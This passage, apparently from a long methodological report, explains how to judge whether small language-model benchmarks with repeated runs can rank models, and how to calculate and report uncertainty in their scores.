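Kotawala proposes a ratio for judging whether a test can resolve a pair of models. The first step is to calculate how many questions it would take to detect a gap as large as the observed one with 80% power:

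N* = (2.80 × standard deviation of the question differences ÷ observed gap)².

The ratio q is the actual number of questions divided by N*. If q is at least 1, the test resolves the pair.

If the two models differ by 10 points on the 20-question test with ten repetitions, N* for new questions is 7.85 × 0.14 / 0.01, or about 110, which makes q 0.18. On the fixed test, the tester can compare repetitions. Detecting a 10-point gap takes about eight repetitions, so ten give a ratio of about 1.3. The result can therefore support a ranking on these 20 questions but not on others like them.

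Kotawala applies the ratio only to new questions, arguing that the gap on the questions already asked is fixed and needs no statistical test. That is true only if the models give the same answers on every run.

For a single pair of models, q is just a stricter significance test, since it is at least 1 exactly when the gap is at least 2.80 standard errors. A gap of 1.96 standard errors is just significant but has a q of 0.49. For example, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B differed by 0.46 points on HellaSwag, which has 10,042 questions. The probability of a gap that large arising by chance was 4.9% under one version of McNemar's test and 5.4% under another. Here q was about one half, which seems a fair description of such a borderline result.

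Eleven of the 40 comparisons between the five models were unresolved. These included every gap of 2 points or less and no gap above 5. Zhou and colleagues found that 12 of 15 neighbouring pairs were unresolved on their much shorter programming test.

A low ratio doesn't mean two models are equally good. The observed gap is uncertain, so a tester planning a study should put the smallest gap that would matter into the formula instead.

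Questions on the same topic can also make a long test less informative than it looks. Kotawala examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with about 12,000 questions in 14 subjects. The fourth and fifth models were 6.6 points apart. Under the simple formula, 432 questions were enough to distinguish them, but allowing for subjects raised that to 13,621, because the gap came mainly from certain subjects. It also raised the number of neighbouring pairs that the benchmark could not distinguish from four of nine to six. Fourteen subjects are few for such an estimate, and other ways of grouping the questions gave between five and nine indistinguishable pairs. A homemade test with five questions on each of four topics could have the same problem, but four topics are too few to measure it.

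### Six models and fifteen comparisons

Six models form 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs. If all six were equally good and the tester checked every pair at the 5% level, the probability of finding at least one false difference would be about 37%. The comparisons overlap, since each model appears in five of them. If they were independent, the probability would be 54%.

The simplest correction for multiple comparisons is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. For 15 comparisons, the level for each is 0.33%, and the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.94. On the fixed 20-question test with ten repetitions, an observed gap then has to be about 9.3 points to be significant, instead of 6.2. For 80% power, the true gap has to be about 12 points, and detecting a 5-point gap with the same power takes about 58 repetitions instead of 32.

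Holm's method is less strict but still keeps the overall error rate at 5%. It tests the clearest difference at 5%/15, the next at 5%/14 and so on, and stops at the first that isn't significant. Tukey's method, designed for comparing every pair, uses a multiplier of 2.85 here.

In Kotawala's 40 comparisons, the Bonferroni correction raised the number of unresolved pairs from 11 to 14. A tester who only wants to know whether a new model beats the current one can avoid most of this loss of sensitivity by choosing that one comparison before seeing any scores.

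### An interval for each model's rank

A table of scores gives every model one rank, even when the scores barely differ. The tester can instead give each model an interval of ranks. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, define a model's true rank as 1 plus the number of models that are strictly better, so tied models share a rank. With M models, the interval runs from

1 + (number of models shown to be better) to M − (number of models shown to be worse).

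The table applies this rule to six invented models, each run ten times on the fixed 20-question test with a within-question variance of 0.10. A difference justifies a ranking if it is at least 9.3 points.

| Model | Score | Shown to be better | Shown to be worse | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | none | D, E, F | 1 to 3 |
| B | 58% | none | E, F | 1 to 4 |
| C | 55% | none | F | 1 to 5 |
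| D | 50% | A | F | 2 to 5 |
| E | 47% | A, B | none | 3 to 6 |
| F | 38% | A, B, C, D | none | 5 to 6 |

Any of the first three models could be the best. For a ranking meant to hold on new questions, the standard error is 8.4 points, so two scores would have to differ by nearly 25 points to justify placing one model above the other. No pair differs by that much, so every model's rank interval would run from 1 to 6.

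Bootstrapping gives such intervals without assuming the same variance for every model. The tester repeatedly draws new data sets from the results and measures how much the scores change. The tester can also rank the models in each new data set and report the range of ranks, but this range can be badly wrong when models are nearly tied. *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) found that intervals made this way tend to be too short, and advises against using the bootstrap for ranks at all.

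The resamples centre on the observed scores, including any chance error in them. If the scores of two equally good models happen to differ by one standard error, the model that is ahead stays ahead in about 84% of resamples.

*Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) describes a bootstrap that works even with ties. It builds intervals for the differences between scores and only then turns them into ranks. For six models and new questions, the steps could be:

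1. Calculate the 15 differences in score and the standard error of each.
2. Draw 20 questions at random from the 20, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep all six models' results for each drawn question together.
3. Recalculate the 15 differences. Find how far each has moved from its original value, in standard errors, and record the largest movement.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times. The value that 95% of the recorded movements fall below replaces 1.96 as the multiplier.
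5. Form the 15 intervals with this multiplier. If an interval excludes zero, that pair is resolved, and the formula above gives the ranks.

To treat the test as fixed, the tester keeps all 20 questions and instead resamples the ten answers to each one. With so little data, both versions give intervals that are slightly too narrow.

In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) resampled prompts to see how often eight open models kept their places in a ranking. The two worst models kept their places in 99% and 86% of resamples, the middle four in 27% to 48%, and the top two in 68% each. These percentages measure how stable the ranking is, not the probability that a model's rank is correct, and the true uncertainty about models with close scores may well be greater.

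Repeatedly checking a ranking leads to more errors, just as repeatedly checking a single score does. Khosravi and Huo simulated six equally accurate models and recalculated ordinary rank intervals 200 times as results came in. At least one interval was wrong at some point in 30% to 51% of the simulations, although the intended rate was 5%.

Their alternative stays valid however often the tester checks the results. For each pair of models, an imaginary gambler bets on each question, always backing the same model to outscore the other. If that model isn't better, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so a large profit is unlikely. The method discards an ordering of the models once the bets that should fail under it have made enough money on average. It reports only what the remaining orderings agree on. The tester has to choose the models in advance and ask the questions in random order. This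 suits long benchmarks, where stopping early for some models saves many calls. On 20 questions, the profits would rarely grow large enough to separate six models.

### Small models on 30-question tests

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, by Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), provides the most relevant evidence on ranking small models. They ran nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on three mathematics tests, using 20 random seeds for each. Scores varied most on AIME'24, which has 30 questions, and AMC'23, which has 40. One more correct answer on AIME'24 raises the score by 3.3 percentage points.

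The text gives the standard deviation between seeds as 5 to 15 points. The upper end must be a mistake or a different measure, since independent answers to 30 questions can't produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points. In a later table based on ten seeds, the largest value on AIME'24 is 8.9, and most are between 3 and 7.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested nine models that other groups had trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The next table shows how much four of them improved on the original. The standard errors are calculated from the reported standard deviations over ten seeds and apply to this fixed set of questions.

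| Model | Gain on AIME'24 | Standard error | Gain on AIME'25 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS2 | 2.6 points | 2.9 | 0.4 points | 2.4 |
| STILL-3 | 6.0 points | 2.3 | 1.7 points | 2.6 |
| FastCuRL | 7.6 points | 2.0 | 4.7 points | 2.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 8.3 points | 2.6 | 8.0 points | 2.1 |

STILL-3's gain on AIME'24 would be significant if it were the only comparison, but it isn't significant after a correction for nine comparisons. FastCuRL's gain is still significant after the correction, and DeepScaleR's is only just significant. The developers of the three Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but in these runs the models gained at most 2.6 points on AIME'24.

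AIME'25 is a rough check on whether a gain extends to new questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret FastCuRL's smaller gain there as a sign of overfitting, meaning its training suited the older test too closely. But the gain was only 2.9 points smaller, about one standard error, so chance could explain the difference.

One recommendation is to use at least ten seeds for small tests. With a typical standard deviation of 5.5 points, ten seeds per model can detect a gap of about 7 points on a fixed 30-question test. That is enough to distinguish the best of these models, but not to detect gains of 2 or 3 points. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) also warns that two sets of five runs on AIME 2025 can give quite different results.

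The models should also run on the same hardware. One Open-RS model's score on AIME'24 varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters, even though Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged over several seeds. If they used their usual ten seeds, sampling alone would produce a spread of roughly 4 to 6 points, so it isn't clear how much of the variation came from the hardware.

### When a single run changes the order

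In *Do Repetitions Matter?*, Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025) ran eight models three times on 105 mathematics problems at temperature 0.7. The four conditions were English and Spanish, each with and without an instruction to reason step by step, which apparently gives 12 single-run rankings. In 10 of the 12, at least one pair of models was in a different order from the ranking based on all three runs.

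This is less serious than it sounds, because eight models form 28 pairs and a single swap makes a ranking count as unstable. If each pair had only a 6% chance of swapping, independently of the others, 82% of rankings would contain a swap. The three-run ranking is also only an estimate, and it includes the run being compared with it, so averaging all three runs unsurprisingly removed the disagreements.

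The conclusions about significance were much more stable. Going from one run to three did not change which models were found to differ significantly from Grok-4, the top scorer, though most of those gaps were large. The paper is also inconsistent about the closest gap. It states in one place that every interval excluded zero and in another that o3-mini was statistically indistinguishable from Grok-4.

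Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues report that three runs reduced the standard error by only about 5%. That figure is hard to interpret because, with their average intraclass correlation of 0.68, three runs should reduce the standard error by about 11% when estimating performance on new questions and 42% when estimating performance on their 105 problems.

### Twenty-three runs of one agent

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) ran the same model 23 times on LiveMCPBench, a test of 95 tasks in which a model has to use software tools. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

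If the tasks were independent, the standard deviation could be at most √(0.694 × 0.306 / 95), or 4.7 points. The observed standard deviation is higher, but 23 runs are too few to show a real difference, since the 95% interval for the true value is about 4.2 to 7.6 points. The gap of 18.9 points between the best and worst runs is also normal for 23 runs, because a standard deviation of 4.7 gives an expected gap of about 18.

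The maximum of 4.7 is for the unlikely case that every task has the same chance of success. If differences in task difficulty accounted for half the variance, the standard deviation would be only 3.3 points, below the interval. Something, such as a change in a shared service, probably made many tasks in a run succeed or fail together, but we can't identify it from the scores alone.

Some of the variation comes from the marking. In every run, another model writes new marking criteria for each task and then grades the reply. Vaghasiya and colleagues didn't regrade a fixed set of replies, so they can't separate the grader's variation from that of the model being tested. Experts disagreed with the grader on 29 of the 95 tasks in one run. More runs would average out the grader's inconsistency, but wouldn't remove any tendency to favour one model's style of answer.

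If two models both varied this much, the difference between single runs would have a standard error of 7.6 points, and the true gap would have to be about 21 points for a test to detect it 80% of the time. With ten runs of each model, a gap of 7 points would be enough.

### How often the better system wins

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) compared ten reasoning strategies (procedures for prompting a model and searching through its answers) and 12 models, running each configuration 30 times. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the best strategy beat its nearest rival in 77% of paired runs. The best model, o4-mini, beat its nearest rival in 88%.

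If the difference in score between two runs is roughly normally distributed, a 77% win rate means that its average is about 0.74 standard deviations. Averaging ten runs of each strategy would raise the better one's chance of coming out ahead to about 99%. Showing a significant difference with 80% power would take about 15 runs of each.

Gemini 3 Flash was clearly the best model over all six tasks, with an average of 0.76 against 0.65 for the next. The evidence on strategies is confusing because the intervals of the top two overlap according to the text but not in the table, which gives 0.45 to 0.46 for one and 0.40 to 0.42 for the other.

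Potatmitis and colleagues calculated that nine runs are enough to detect whether a system is too variable for a 5-point difference to be reliable. This calculation is about how much scores vary, so it doesn't show that nine runs are enough to rank any two systems whose scores differ by 5 points.

### Rankings that hold up

Some rankings are much more stable. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested eight models on conversations in which new facts can overturn an earlier conclusion. Each of 20 seeds generated a new set of 30 conversations for each of two kinds of reasoning, so the scores varied with both the questions and the answers. The standard deviations were only 2.4 to 5.4 points, and the intraclass correlation was 0.949, where 1 would mean that scores never changed between seeds.

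One reason is the length of the tests. Each conversation contains several questions, so each seed had roughly 380 questions for one kind of reasoning and 130 for the other.

The other reason is that the models differed so much, with average scores ranging from 47% to 93%. The intraclass correlation compares differences between seeds with differences between models, so if the averages had a standard deviation of 3 points instead of 14, the same noise would give a correlation of about 0.45.

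A high overall correlation doesn't show which of two models with close scores is better. On one kind of reasoning, two Gemma 4 models averaged 79.1% and 79.0%, so their order in a run with a single seed would be almost random. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 averaged 13 points more than the 8-billion version, so it would rank higher with almost any seed.

On a short test, a few runs can also be enough to rank two models if the gap between them is large. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports AIME 2024 scores for three seeds, each averaged over eight answers per question. The small model Qwen3-1.7B scored 43.8%, 47.5% and 42.9%, while the larger OLMo-3-7B-Think scored 71.7%, 67.9% and 70.8%. The larger model's lowest score was 20.4 points above the smaller one's highest, so the first two seeds alone would have given the same ranking.

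### When ten repetitions are enough

The next table shows how large the true gap has to be for 80% power, using the variances and correlation from the example.

| What the ranking is about | Ten repetitions | Unlimited repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| These 20 questions, two models | 9 points | any gap |
| These 20 questions, six models | 12 points | any gap |
| New questions, 20 in the test, two models | 23 points | 22 points |
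| New questions, 20 in the test, six models | 32 points | 29 points |
| New questions, 100 in the test, two models | 10 points | 10 points |

Ten repetitions are enough to rank two models on a fixed test of this length if their scores differ by about 9 points or more. They aren't enough to separate models a few points apart, to rank models on a single question, or to rank six models with similar scores. If the ranking is meant to hold for new questions, resolving a smaller gap takes more questions, not more repetitions.

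A tester who only needs to pick a model can accept weaker evidence. If one model is truly 5 points better on these 20 questions, it will score higher after ten repetitions about 94% of the time. If it is only 2 points better, that falls to about 74%, but the wrong choice is then only 2 points worse. The winner's score will tend to be too high, as the best score from six orderings does. If six models are equally good, the top score after ten repetitions will be about 3 points above the true value on average, so the tester should run the chosen model again before quoting a pass rate.

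## How should the result of a small test be calculated and reported?

Ten runs of the 20-question test give a table of 200 marks, with a row for each question and a column for each run. Suppose the model gets six questions right every time, six wrong every time, and the other eight right 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7 and 8 times out of ten. That makes 102 correct answers, or 51%. Suppose also that the ten runs score between 40% and 60%.

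Most methods give a score of 51%. Their estimates of its uncertainty differ, mainly because some assume the test would always use the same questions and others allow for new ones.

### Averaging each question first

Miller averages the repeated answers to each question before calculating a standard error:

1. Average the marks in each row, which gives 20 pass rates.
2. Calculate the standard deviation of the 20 pass rates, dividing by 19. Here it is 0.41.
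3. Divide by √20. The standard error is 9.2 points.

This standard error applies when the score is used to estimate performance on new questions, and it assumes that the tester drew the test questions independently from a larger set. It is close to the 8.9 points calculated earlier from the assumed variances.

For the fixed-test reading, the tester needs only the within-question variance. As in the pilot described earlier, this is the average of r(1 − r) × 10/9 over the questions, where r is a question's pass rate. Here it is 0.10, so the standard error is again 2.2 points. The answers must be independent for this method to work, but the questions can come from anywhere. If the questions share a prompt, the tester uses the standard deviation of the run scores instead. Here that is 6.6 points, so the standard error is 6.6/√10, or 2.1 points.

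The correction factor is larger when there are fewer repetitions. With four answers per question it is 4/3 instead of 10/9, and leaving it out makes the interval 13% too narrow. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) tested several intervals by simulating fixed mathematics tests with four answers per question. A 95% interval based on the variation within each question contained the true score only 87.75% of the time, probably in part because it lacked this correction.

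In the same simulations, the pooled normal interval had almost ideal coverage, at 95.99%. This is surprising because Zhou and colleagues found that pooled intervals are about twice as wide as a fixed test requires, which should push coverage close to 100%. The simulated success probabilities came from a fitted statistical model and may have been less extreme than real ones. Scores near 0 or 100%, where normal intervals tend to be too narrow, may also have lowered the average coverage.

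When the answer is a single token, the tester may not need to repeat the test. Miller recommends scoring each question by the model's probability of the correct token. This gives p_i directly and removes the sampling noise, so one pass through the test is as good as unlimited runs. The method doesn't work if the model reasons before it answers.

### When 1.96 standard errors are too few

Miller uses the usual 95% interval, which relies on the average of many independent values being roughly normally distributed (the central limit theorem, or CLT). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) that this approximation is unsafe for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

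They used simulation to test how often each kind of interval contained the true score. They drew 100 true scores evenly from 0 to 100% and generated 200 sets of results for each score at each of four test lengths (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). That made 80,000 sets of results, with one answer per question. They repeated the whole experiment with five random seeds.

With 100 questions, the nominal 95% normal interval contained the true score 92.5% of the time. Agresti and Coull had already calculated that it does so far less often on much shorter tests.

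The normal interval's coverage depends on the true score. With 20 questions asked once each, it covers a true score of 50% about 96% of the time, but a true score of 90% only 88% of the time. The Wilson interval described earlier covers the 90% score about 96% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Beta posterior for a single model. They also show real results from a 20-question test of tool use, where some normal intervals extended above 100% and others had zero width.

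They also simulated comparisons between two models, and the normal intervals again contained the true value too rarely on short tests. They recommend comparing models tested on the same questions with a Bayesian method that allows for the correlation between the two sets of marks.

Bowyer and colleagues don't give a number of questions above which the normal interval is always safe. They point out that their alternatives are about as easy to calculate and do no worse on long tests. With a uniform prior, though, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on small tests when the true scores came from a narrower range than the prior assumed.

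Their simulations don't cover repeated answers, so a tester with ten runs has to adapt the advice. For a score near the middle, replacing 1.96 with the multiplier from the t distribution, which is 2.09 for 20 questions, is enough. The interval for new questions is then 51% plus or minus 19 points, or 32% to 70%. Using 1.96 would give plus or minus 18 points, so the correction is small here.

For a very high or low score, one rough solution is to put an effective number of questions into the Wilson formula:

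effective number = score × (1 − score) ÷ (standard error)².

Suppose a model always gets 19 of the 20 questions right and always gets the other one wrong. Its standard error for new questions is 5 points, and the t interval runs from 85% to an impossible 105%. The effective number of questions is 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.05² = 19, which gives a Wilson interval from 76% to 99%. If the model gets every answer right, the standard error is zero and the formula for the effective number divides by zero. The tester should then use the actual number of questions, which gives a Wilson interval that starts at 84%.

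Much of Miller's advice still applies to short tests. The tester should average by question, never treat repeated answers as separate questions, and compare models on the same questions. But the normal interval needs replacing, because Miller had much longer tests in mind. In one of Miller's examples, detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes 969 questions.

### Questions that belong together

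Some tests ask several questions about one text, or the same question in several languages. Such questions provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones, and clustered standard errors allow for this:

1. Subtract the overall score from each question's pass rate.
2. Add up these differences within each group of related questions.
3. Square each group's total and add up the squares.
4. Take the square root and divide by the number of questions.

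If the 20 questions formed ten pairs, and the two questions in each pair always had the same pass rate, the standard error would rise from 9 points to about 13. It would stay at about 9 if the questions in a pair were no more alike than any others.

Miller measured how accounting for clustering changes the standard error of scores for Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on only 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it hardly changed.

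The method assumes that the groups are independent and numerous. With a single group, the differences add up to zero, so the standard error is zero. With four equal groups, the formula understates the variance by about a quarter on average, and the right multiplier is about 3.2 instead of 1.96. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals contained the true value too rarely on small tests, and that only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage at every test length.

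Clustering isn't always necessary. Related questions cause no problem on the fixed-test reading because the questions don't change. A tester who will only ever use the model on the same four topics doesn't need to treat the topics as a sample either.

### Resampling the table

The bootstrap, described earlier for comparing models, also works for a single model's score. Zhou and colleagues use a two-level version:

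1. Draw 20 questions at random from the 20, with replacement.
2. For each drawn question, draw ten marks at random from its ten, with replacement.
3. Calculate the average of the 200 marks.
4. Repeat several thousand times. The middle 95% of the averages is the interval.

The full procedure gives an interval for the model's score on new questions. Leaving out step 1 gives an interval for its score on the fixed test. Leaving out step 2 gives the clustered bootstrap, which keeps all of a prompt's answers together and also applies to new questions. *PersistBench* (2026) uses this method to estimate how often models fail.

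*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes the two-level version as more conservative than the clustered one, because the observed pass rates already contain sampling noise and step 2 adds more. In the example, the standard error is 8.9 points without step 2 and 9.2 with it, so the choice makes little difference.

The number of repetitions matters more when the test questions are treated as fixed, because the bootstrap estimate of the variance of an average of n values is too small by a factor of (n − 1)/n. This makes the standard error about 5% too small with ten answers per question and 29% too small with two.

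When the questions share a prompt, the marks from one run are linked, so the tester should resample whole runs rather than individual marks. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) describes a suitable scheme: resample the runs, then resample one set of questions and use it for all of those runs. This scheme can fail badly with very few runs. If nearly all the variation is between runs and each of two equally good methods has only two runs, the nominal 95% interval for their difference includes zero only two-thirds of the time.

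A bootstrap also can't produce a failure that the model never made. If all 200 marks are right, every resampled table scores 100% and the interval has no width. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* tests a correction that, before resampling, adds an invented group containing one success and one failure, which in a test like this one would be an extra question. Bowyer and colleagues found that ordinary bootstrap intervals did poorly on short tests. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the measure is complicated.

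### Modelling the difficulty of the questions

A mixed-effects logistic regression describes each question's success probability with an equation. The simplest version is

log-odds of p_i = a + u_i,

where a is the model's general level and u_i makes question i easier or harder. The regression assumes that the u_i follow a normal distribution. Software estimates a and the spread of that distribution from the table.

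If the score is meant to describe performance on new questions, the tester averages the success probability over the whole distribution of difficulty. Using the probability for a question of average difficulty instead would be a mistake. For example, if a is 2 and the standard deviation of u is 2, the model has an 88% chance of answering a question of average difficulty correctly, but its average score is 78%. If the score is meant to describe performance on this fixed test, the tester averages the estimated probabilities for the 20 questions.

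The method is more useful with several models, because each model's results help show how hard a question is. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the report behind the NIST announcement on benchmark and generalized accuracy, recommends the method and applies it to 22 large models and three benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, it gave similar scores to simple averaging, with narrower intervals for new questions.

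The regression can also show differences that an average does not. The tested models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic problems. They answered each table problem more consistently, but their performance varied more from one table problem to another.

The narrower intervals depend on the assumed distribution being roughly right. In the 20-question test, 12 questions always get the same mark, and the table can't show whether their success probabilities are exactly 0 or 1 or just close, which makes a very large difference on the log-odds scale. Zhou and colleagues had a related problem with their programming results, because the Beta distribution they fitted was sensitive when most probabilities were near 0 or 1. Simple averages are safer with one model and 20 questions.

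A Bayesian hierarchical model adds priors for the average score and for the spread of question difficulty, and it estimates that spread from the results. The method of Hariri and colleagues instead gives every success probability an independent, uniform prior, which pulled a 95% score down to 87.5% in an earlier example.

Bowyer and colleagues' model for groups of related questions is a simple example. A tester can use it for repeated answers by treating each question as a group:

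1. Draw 10,000 pairs of values from the priors. In each pair, θ is the average score over all questions and d controls how alike the questions are.
2. For each pair, calculate how probable the 20 observed pass counts would be.
3. Redraw 10,000 values of θ, giving each a chance proportional to that probability.
4. Take the middle 95% of the redrawn values as the interval.

The interval is for new questions. In this model, the intraclass correlation is 1/(d + 1), so the 20-question test's correlation of 0.6 corresponds to a d of about 0.67. The method assumes that success probabilities follow a Beta distribution. This assumption may not hold, but it suits this test better than a normal distribution of log-odds because a Beta distribution can place many questions near 0 and 1.

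### What evaluators do now

Leading evaluators repeat small tests, but the number of repetitions varies widely. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the company's index of model performance. The page is undated, but Artificial Analysis (2026) described version 5 as upcoming on September 4. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes its practice on another undated page. The table shows some of their smaller tests.

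| Evaluator | Test | Questions or tasks | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | CritPt v2, hard subset (science) | 40 | 5 |
| Artificial Analysis | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work in a computer terminal) | 66 | 3 |
| Artificial Analysis | AA-Briefcase v1.1 (office projects) | 91 | 1 |
| Artificial Analysis | GDP.pdf (long documents) | 100 | 5 |
| Epoch AI | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 198 | 16 |

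CritPt and Terminal-Bench each produce about 200 answers. If their variance components matched those of the 20-question test, both scores would have a standard error of 2.2 points on the fixed questions. For new questions, the standard error would be 6.5 points on CritPt and 5.3 on Terminal-Bench. Artificial Analysis runs its largest tests, with 1,000 and 3,000 questions, only once.

Epoch AI also runs most models 16 times on a set of competition mathematics problems and eight times on a larger mathematics benchmark. It shows one standard error on each side of the score, an interval that covers the true value about 68% of the time, not 95%. For one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it reports 0.55 ± 0.03 on GPQA Diamond. With the invented variance components, 16 runs of 198 questions would have a standard error of 2.8 points for new questions and 0.6 for the fixed test. The reported error of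 3 points is close to the first figure, so it seems to be for new questions.

Specialists follow these practices, but *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports that only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers included any statistics.

### What the official guidance asks for

No recent official document sets a required number of repetitions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) has ten members, including the UK and the US. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026) tells evaluators to run several trials per question, balance the number against their budget and record the choice. It also asks for standard errors or intervals, full logs and a clear statement of how they combined the answers to each question.

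NAAIMES also advises evaluators to improve their prompts on questions other than the ones they report. It points to a protocol from the UK AI Security Institute and suggests keeping 20 to 30% of the questions for the final test. In a 20-question test, that would leave only four to six, so anyone writing a small test should add a few questions for trying out prompts.

In the US, NIST announced a draft guide in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on January 30, 2026, with comments open until March 31. One of the guide's three sections covers analysis and reporting. Keller and colleagues' statistical report followed in February.

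Research communities have issued guidelines too, but Arawjo finds them vague about small tests. Guidelines for software engineering recommend appropriate inferential statistics, with options such as the bootstrap, which was often unreliable on small samples in Arawjo's simulations. Arawjo's program, evalstats, chooses a method based on the type and amount of data. It gives no statistics for fewer than 15 questions, so a 20-question test is only just above its minimum.

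### What to report

A reader should be able to repeat the test and recalculate the interval. For a small model, the report should include:

- How the tester gave the test: separate calls, one shared prompt or a conversation, with the exact prompt and any standing instructions.
- The orderings, if questions shared a context: how many there were, how the tester chose them and how many runs each had.
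- The numbers of questions and repetitions, and whether the tester fixed them in advance. If questions are related, the number of groups belongs here too.
- The temperature, other sampling settings and token limit. Defaults aren't a safe guide, because common testing programs use temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 for GPQA Diamond, as a newsletter post from Epoch AI shows.
- The seeds, and whether each answer had its own.
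- The exact model version and any quantisation, which means storing the parameters with fewer bits to save memory.
- The serving software and its version, the hardware, the batch size and whether caching was on. For a hosted model, the provider matters as well.
- The marking rule. If another model marked the answers, the tester should check a sample by hand.
- The interval, how the tester calculated it, and whether it is for these questions or for new ones.
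- The number of correct answers for each question. Readers can then calculate other measures, such as the share of questions that the model gets right at least half the time.
- The number of failed calls, cut-off replies and unreadable answers, and how the tester counted them.

The way answers in the wrong format are marked can change a score considerably. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a small model, averaged 15% over Epoch AI's 16 runs of GPQA Diamond, although guessing would give 25%. Epoch AI attributes this to answers in the wrong format, which got no marks. Giving them no marks is fair if the model's output has to go straight into other software, but the score then measures formatting as well as knowledge.

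A failed call, unlike an unreadable answer, gives no evidence about the model. Artificial Analysis retries failed calls up to 30 times. In its newsletter experiment, Epoch AI deliberately counted calls that still failed after a few retries as wrong answers, and some providers' scores fell substantially because those providers had limited the number of requests. A tester should repeat a failed call but not an unreadable answer, since repeating the question until the model gives a readable answer would raise the score.

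### A good report and two misleading ones

A report on the ten runs could read like this:

> The model answered 51% of the questions correctly (102 of 200 answers, from 20 questions asked ten times each). The 95% interval is 47% to 55% for these 20 questions, based on the variation within questions, and 32% to 70% for new questions of the same kind, based on the variation between question averages and a t multiplier. The model got six questions right every time, six wrong every time, and the other eight right between three and eight times. The attached table gives the count for each question, along with the prompts and all replies. Each question had its own call, with no earlier questions in the context. The temperature was 0.7, the token limit was 2,000 and every answer had a different seed. The model has 8 billion parameters, stored in 4 bits, and ran on one local GPU, one request at a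 time, with caching off. The attached file lists the exact model and software versions. A fixed rule compared each final answer with the key. Three replies that reached the token limit and one with no readable answer count as wrong. No calls failed. The tester chose ten runs in advance and used them all.

Reporting only that "the model scored 60% on our test" would be misleading. That was the best of the ten runs, 9 points above their average, and readers would not know that the tester ran the test more than once.

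"51% ± 2.2" is misleading in a less obvious way. It uses the correct average, but a reader can't tell what the second number means. The same 200 marks could produce any of these:

| Number after the ± | What it is |
|---|---|
| 2.2 points | Standard error for these 20 questions |
| 4.4 points | 95% interval for these 20 questions |
| 6.6 points | Standard deviation of the ten run scores |
| 6.9 points | 95% interval from wrongly pooling all 200 answers |
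| 9.2 points | Standard error for new questions |
| 19 points | 95% interval for new questions |

Someone who needs a model that gets at least 45% of new questions right might accept this one after reading "51% ± 2.2". The interval from 32% to 70% shows that 20 questions aren't enough to tell whether the model meets that requirement.
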